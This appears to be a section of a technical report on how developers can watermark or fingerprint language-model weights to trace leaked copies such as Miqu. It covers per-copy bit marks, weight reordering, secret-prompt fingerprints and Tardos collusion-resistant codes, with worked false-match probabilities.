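A developer that gives customers plain weights can't rule out a leak, but it can mark the copies so that it recognises one that turns up in public. Mensch described the leaked model as watermarked without saying what kind of mark Mistral had used. Some marks show only which developer made a model, while others differ from copy to copy and also show which customer received that copy.

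### Ownership marks and recipient marks

An ownership mark helps a developer prove that a model sold under another name is its own, but it can't reveal the source of a leak, because every customer's copy has the same mark. To trace a leak, the developer has to put a different mark in each copy before sending it out, and record who received which. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, point out that methods of this kind are no use for a model already in circulation.

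Researchers often call marks that identify a copy's recipient "fingerprints". The word is confusing because it also covers traits that nobody deliberately added, such as the similarity between Miqu's weights and Llama 2's.

A developer can put a mark in the text a model writes or in the model's weights. Text marks are subtle patterns in the wording that help show which model wrote a passage, but they protect weights poorly. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* that someone who runs the model on their own machine can detect and remove the pattern. If the developer's software adds the pattern, the holder of the weights can use other software. Most people ran Miqu with llama.cpp or PyTorch, so a mark added by Mistral's own software would not have come with the files.

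A mark in the weights stays with the file. The developer can read some marks only from the file, while others also affect the model's answers, so the developer can check for them through an API. *SEAL* (2025) describes an ownership mark that can be checked either way. Miqu's files were public, so Mistral could have used either kind.

### Small changes to chosen weights

The simplest weight mark is a set of tiny changes at secret positions. Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *EmMark*, designed one for quantised models, in which each weight is a small whole number:

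1. Score the weights in each table. The best candidates are large, so that adding 1 makes little difference, and belong to parts of the table that matter a lot to the model. A thief who scrambles those parts to destroy the mark will damage the model too.
2. Use a secret random seed to choose positions among the best candidates.
3. Add 1 to the weight at each chosen position or subtract 1 from it, following a secret sequence of bits.

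Suppose the weights at four positions are 5, −6, 4 and −5, and the sequence is +1, −1, −1, +1. The marked copy then contains 6, −7, 3 and −4. The developer reads the mark by subtracting the original weights from the suspect copy's, which gives the sequence back.

Zhang and Koushanfar put 40 bits in each table of their four-bit models. One model, with 2.7 billion parameters, has 192 such tables and so has room for 7,680 bits. They intended the method to prove ownership, but a developer could also trace leaks with it by giving each customer a different sequence of bits.

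### The chance of a false match

An unrelated copy could match a customer's mark by luck. If each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the chance of matching all 40 bits of one customer's mark is 0.5⁴⁰, or about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. With 50 customers, the chance of matching any of them is about

50 × 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 5 in 100 billion.

A leaked copy may have lost some bits through later changes to the model, so a developer would normally accept an imperfect match. This makes false matches much more likely, but a longer mark more than compensates:

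| Length of mark | Bits that must match | Chance of a false match with any of 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 40 | 5 in 100 billion |
| 40 bits | 36 | 5 in a million |
| 80 bits | 72 | 1 in a trillion |

These figures cover only coincidence. A mistake in the developer's records could still lead it to accuse the wrong customer.

### Reordering and rescaling

The order of a model's hidden units makes no difference to its answers, so a developer can use the order itself as a mark. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, published this idea three months before the Miqu leak. They used three kinds of change that cancel out inside the model:

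- **Reordering:** move hidden units or attention heads to new positions, and rearrange the connected tables to match.
- **Rescaling:** multiply a scaling value by some factor and divide the weights that follow it by the same factor. For example, 0.5 × 0.08 and 2 × 0.02 both give 0.04.
- **Rotation:** turn pairs of numbers in the query and key tables by the same angle, which leaves the comparison between queries and keys unchanged.

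The developer prepares 256 possible arrangements for each place in the model, so choosing one stores one byte. Fernandez and colleagues used two places per layer for reordering, which gives 64 bytes in a Llama model with 32 layers. All three kinds together gave 160 bytes. To read a byte, the developer applies each of the 256 arrangements to the original weights and checks which result is closest to the suspect copy.

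The method needs no training. Reordering a 70-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds on ordinary processors, so a developer could prepare a separate copy for every customer. The answers change very slightly in practice because computers round the rescaled weights.

A serious weakness of the method is that a thief can also reorder the model without reducing its quality. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method can erase the customer's identity, and that the developer can then still show that the model is an unauthorised copy but not who leaked it.

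### Trained responses to secret prompts

A developer can also train a model to give particular answers to secret prompts, then send those prompts to a suspect model to see if it gives the same answers. Training on random words harms the model, but obvious answers don't work either because unmarked models will give them too. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose answers between these extremes. They ranked the possible next tokens from most to least likely, skipped the top ones that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three. The resulting answers were sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% under the original model.

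One method put 24,576 identifying prompts into a model with 8 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. Developers need a large supply because each customer's copy needs a different set. A prompt may also become public once the developer has used it as evidence, and a company running a stolen copy can then block it.

Fine-tuning makes a model forget some of the answers, but the developer doesn't need all of them. Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an unmarked model gives more than m of M secret answers, when the developer picked each answer from k candidates:

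exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

With 100 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 60 correct answers, the limit is about 7 in 10 million.

A company that runs a stolen model as a service can also interfere with the answers before sending them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that this can hide marks like those of Nasery and colleagues with less than a 5% loss in quality. This interference would matter less in a case like Miqu's, because the developer could download the leaked files and run them itself.

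### Newer methods and how well marks survive

Two methods from 2026 were designed for tracing from the start. One of them, *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation receives a copy of the model and could leak it, so the central server puts a different secret-prompt mark in each copy. *EmbTracker* reports that the marks identified the source in nearly 100% of checks.

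Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite the leak of Mistral's model as a reason for their work. Their method gives each customer a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each value at each position, and prepares a customer's copy by adding the 16 sets for that customer's code, with no further training. A secret prompt makes the model's router choose an unusual expert, which reveals one symbol. The developer can also find the 16 sets directly in the weights. In tests with up to 10,000 customers, Liu and colleagues identified every copy. The method works only for mixtures of experts, so Mistral could have used it on Mixtral but not on Miqu.

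| Method | Amount tested | Effect on quality | After quantisation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight changes (Zhang and Koushanfar) | 40 bits per table; quality fell above 100 | None measurable | Developer adds the mark after quantising | Add-on adapters leave the marked weights unchanged |
| Reordering, rescaling and rotation (Fernandez and colleagues) | 160 bytes | 1.8% of predicted tokens changed | 99.4% of bytes readable at three bits | All bytes readable |
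| Secret prompts (Nasery and colleagues) | 24,576 prompts | No significant loss | Zhao and colleagues report high resistance for a similar mark | Over 60% of 8,192 answers remained |
| Code in a mixture of experts (Liu and colleagues) | 16 symbols | 3.1% of accuracy lost on average | Whole code readable from the weights at three bits | At least 98% of symbols readable |

The researchers used different models and tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Individual losses can also be larger than the average. Liu and colleagues call the effect on quality negligible, but one of their five models fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on a reading test.

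### Why comparing copies weakens tracing

Two customers who compare their copies can see where the weights differ. If the copies are otherwise identical, each difference is part of a mark, and the customers can mix their copies into one whose mark belongs to neither of them. They can't find the positions where their marks agree. Tracing methods rely on this limit, which *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) calls the marking assumption.

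With random 40-bit marks, any two customers' marks agree on about 20 bits. If two customers combine their copies, choosing at random between their versions of the other 20 bits, the mixed copy matches each of their marks on about 30. An innocent customer's mark matches on about 20, but with 48 innocent customers there is a 5% chance that at least one matches on 30 or more. The developer would have only a list of suspects, and a larger group of colluders would leave even less evidence.

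Codes that Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, invented for this problem can still identify at least one of the colluders. For each position in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, the developer compares its code with every customer's and adds up a score. In Laarhoven and de Weger's version, a customer who shares a 1 with the leaked copy gets √((1 − p)/p) points, so rare matches count most. With p = 0.1, the scores are:

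| Customer's bit | Leaked copy's bit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.33 |

Innocent customers score zero on average, because they don't influence the leaked code. The colluders' scores rise with every position, whichever of their bits they choose, because they don't know p and can't alter the bits they share.

Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a code of this length is enough:

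length = 23.79 × c² × ln(n/ε),

where c is the largest number of colluders the developer wants to guard against, n the number of customers, and ε the accepted chance of accusing anyone innocent. For 2 colluders, 50 customers and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the length is 23.79 × 4 × 10.82 ≈ 1,030 bits. The developer accuses anyone who scores above 174. An innocent customer's score typically strays about 32 points from zero, so it is very unlikely to get that high.

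| Colluders | Bits needed for 50 customers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,030 |
| 4 | 4,120 |
| 10 | 25,700 |

The code's length grows with the square of the number of colluders because they split a roughly constant number of points per position. Each member of a group of ten therefore gains only a fifth as much as each member of a pair. Random variation in the scores grows only with the square root of the length, so the code has to be 5² = 25 times as long for a colluder's score to stand out as clearly as before. Tardos proved that no code can do fundamentally better. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the length of the best earlier codes grew with the fourth power, so doubling the number of colluders made them 16 times as long instead of 4. The number of customers has much less effect on length, and going from 50 to 5,000 lengthens the code by only 43%.

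The 7,680 bits in Zhang and Koushanfar's example would be enough for a code against four colluders, but not ten.

### Collusion in language models

The marking assumption is less reliable for trained responses than for bits in a file. If two customers average the weights of their copies, the resulting model may answer a secret prompt in a way that neither copy did. In *BlackCATT* (2026), Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues found that averaging two image classifiers kept their accuracy but badly damaged the marks. They therefore combined Tardos codes with training that prepares the marks for such averaging.

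Nasery and colleagues used a simpler scheme, assigning each secret prompt to the copies of a random selection of customers. Colluders' copies then have some prompts in common, which the colluders can't recognise by comparing answers. In a simulation with 2,048 customers and three colluders, about 500 prompts per copy were enough to identify a colluder almost every time. The number of prompts needed for a guarantee rises steeply with the size of the group, but the colluders' costs also rise if they have to run all their copies for every question.

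Liu and colleagues based their customer codes on Tardos's method. With 64 sets of weight changes and 100 customers, they could always identify at least one of the customers who had averaged their copies together, provided there were no more than 30. With 10,000 customers, the limit was five.

Other researchers try to make comparing copies less useful. Guo and colleagues add random noise to unmarked weights so that differences between copies no longer reveal the marks. For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes copies that can't be combined into a working model.

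Mensch blamed a single employee of one customer for the Miqu leak. If that is right, the leak involved no collusion, and even a short mark would have been enough to tell "a few" customers apart.

### What Miqu's mark could have been

The public sources found for this report don't show what Miqu's watermark was or whether it identified the leaker. Outsiders haven't found a watermark, but this isn't evidence that Mensch was wrong to say there was one, because reading a mark in the weights usually requires the original weights or a secret key, and nobody is likely to guess a secret prompt that would reveal a mark.

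Mistral probably did not mark Miqu by reordering its hidden units throughout the model, because the Stanford test showed that they are still in the same order as Llama 2's. However, the test combined the results from all 80 layers, so Mistral could have reordered the units in some of them. The test also did not examine the attention heads.

Rescaling is also possible, and outsiders could look for it by comparing Miqu's scaling values with Llama 2's. Fernandez and colleagues used factors between 0.1 and 10, and changes that large should be obvious. Mistral could have used factors closer to 1, which would be difficult to distinguish from the effects of its retraining.

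If Mistral quantised the model before sharing it, as a user claimed on the page for arthurmensch's edit, the mark was probably already in the quantised file. If the leaker quantised it, the mark's survival would depend on its type. Very small changes can disappear in rounding. Zhang and Koushanfar tried SpecMark, an older method for unquantised models, on quantised weights and recovered none of the mark, because the changes were too small to move a weight to the next whole number. But Fernandez and colleagues' marks were almost entirely readable at three bits, and Miqu's largest file has more than five. A mark Mistral designed with quantisation in mind should have survived.

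The smaller files might have lost a mark that the largest one kept. In the earlier example of a block of weights, a two-bit step was about ten times as large as a five-bit step. If Mistral had moved selected weights by one five-bit step, rounding to two bits would have erased about nine out of ten of those changes. Losing the mark there would not have protected the leaker, because miqudev also uploaded the five-bit file. 152334H's 16-bit copy was made from the five-bit file, so it should contain any mark in that file.

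If only one customer had received that version of the model, an ownership mark might have been enough for Mistral to trace the leak to that customer, without a recipient mark.

### What a mark can't show

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a file, and once the files are public, it doesn't help to get them back.

Even a readable recipient mark shows only whose copy leaked. The mark would be the same whether the customer's employee uploaded the copy or an intruder stole it from the customer's server. The customer could also argue that the leak came from the developer, whose staff may have had access to the marked copy before delivery. A developer can weaken that argument by limiting who handles finished copies and keeping a log.

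To trace a leak to one employee, the developer or the customer would have to give each person a separately marked copy. For 20 people and a model of Miqu's size, that means 20 files of 48.8 GB, or nearly a terabyte. Employees could also compare their copies to find the marks, so the marks would need a code that resists collusion. Most companies would instead put one copy on a shared server. The mark would then lead only to that server, and the customer would need its access logs to find out who had copied the file.
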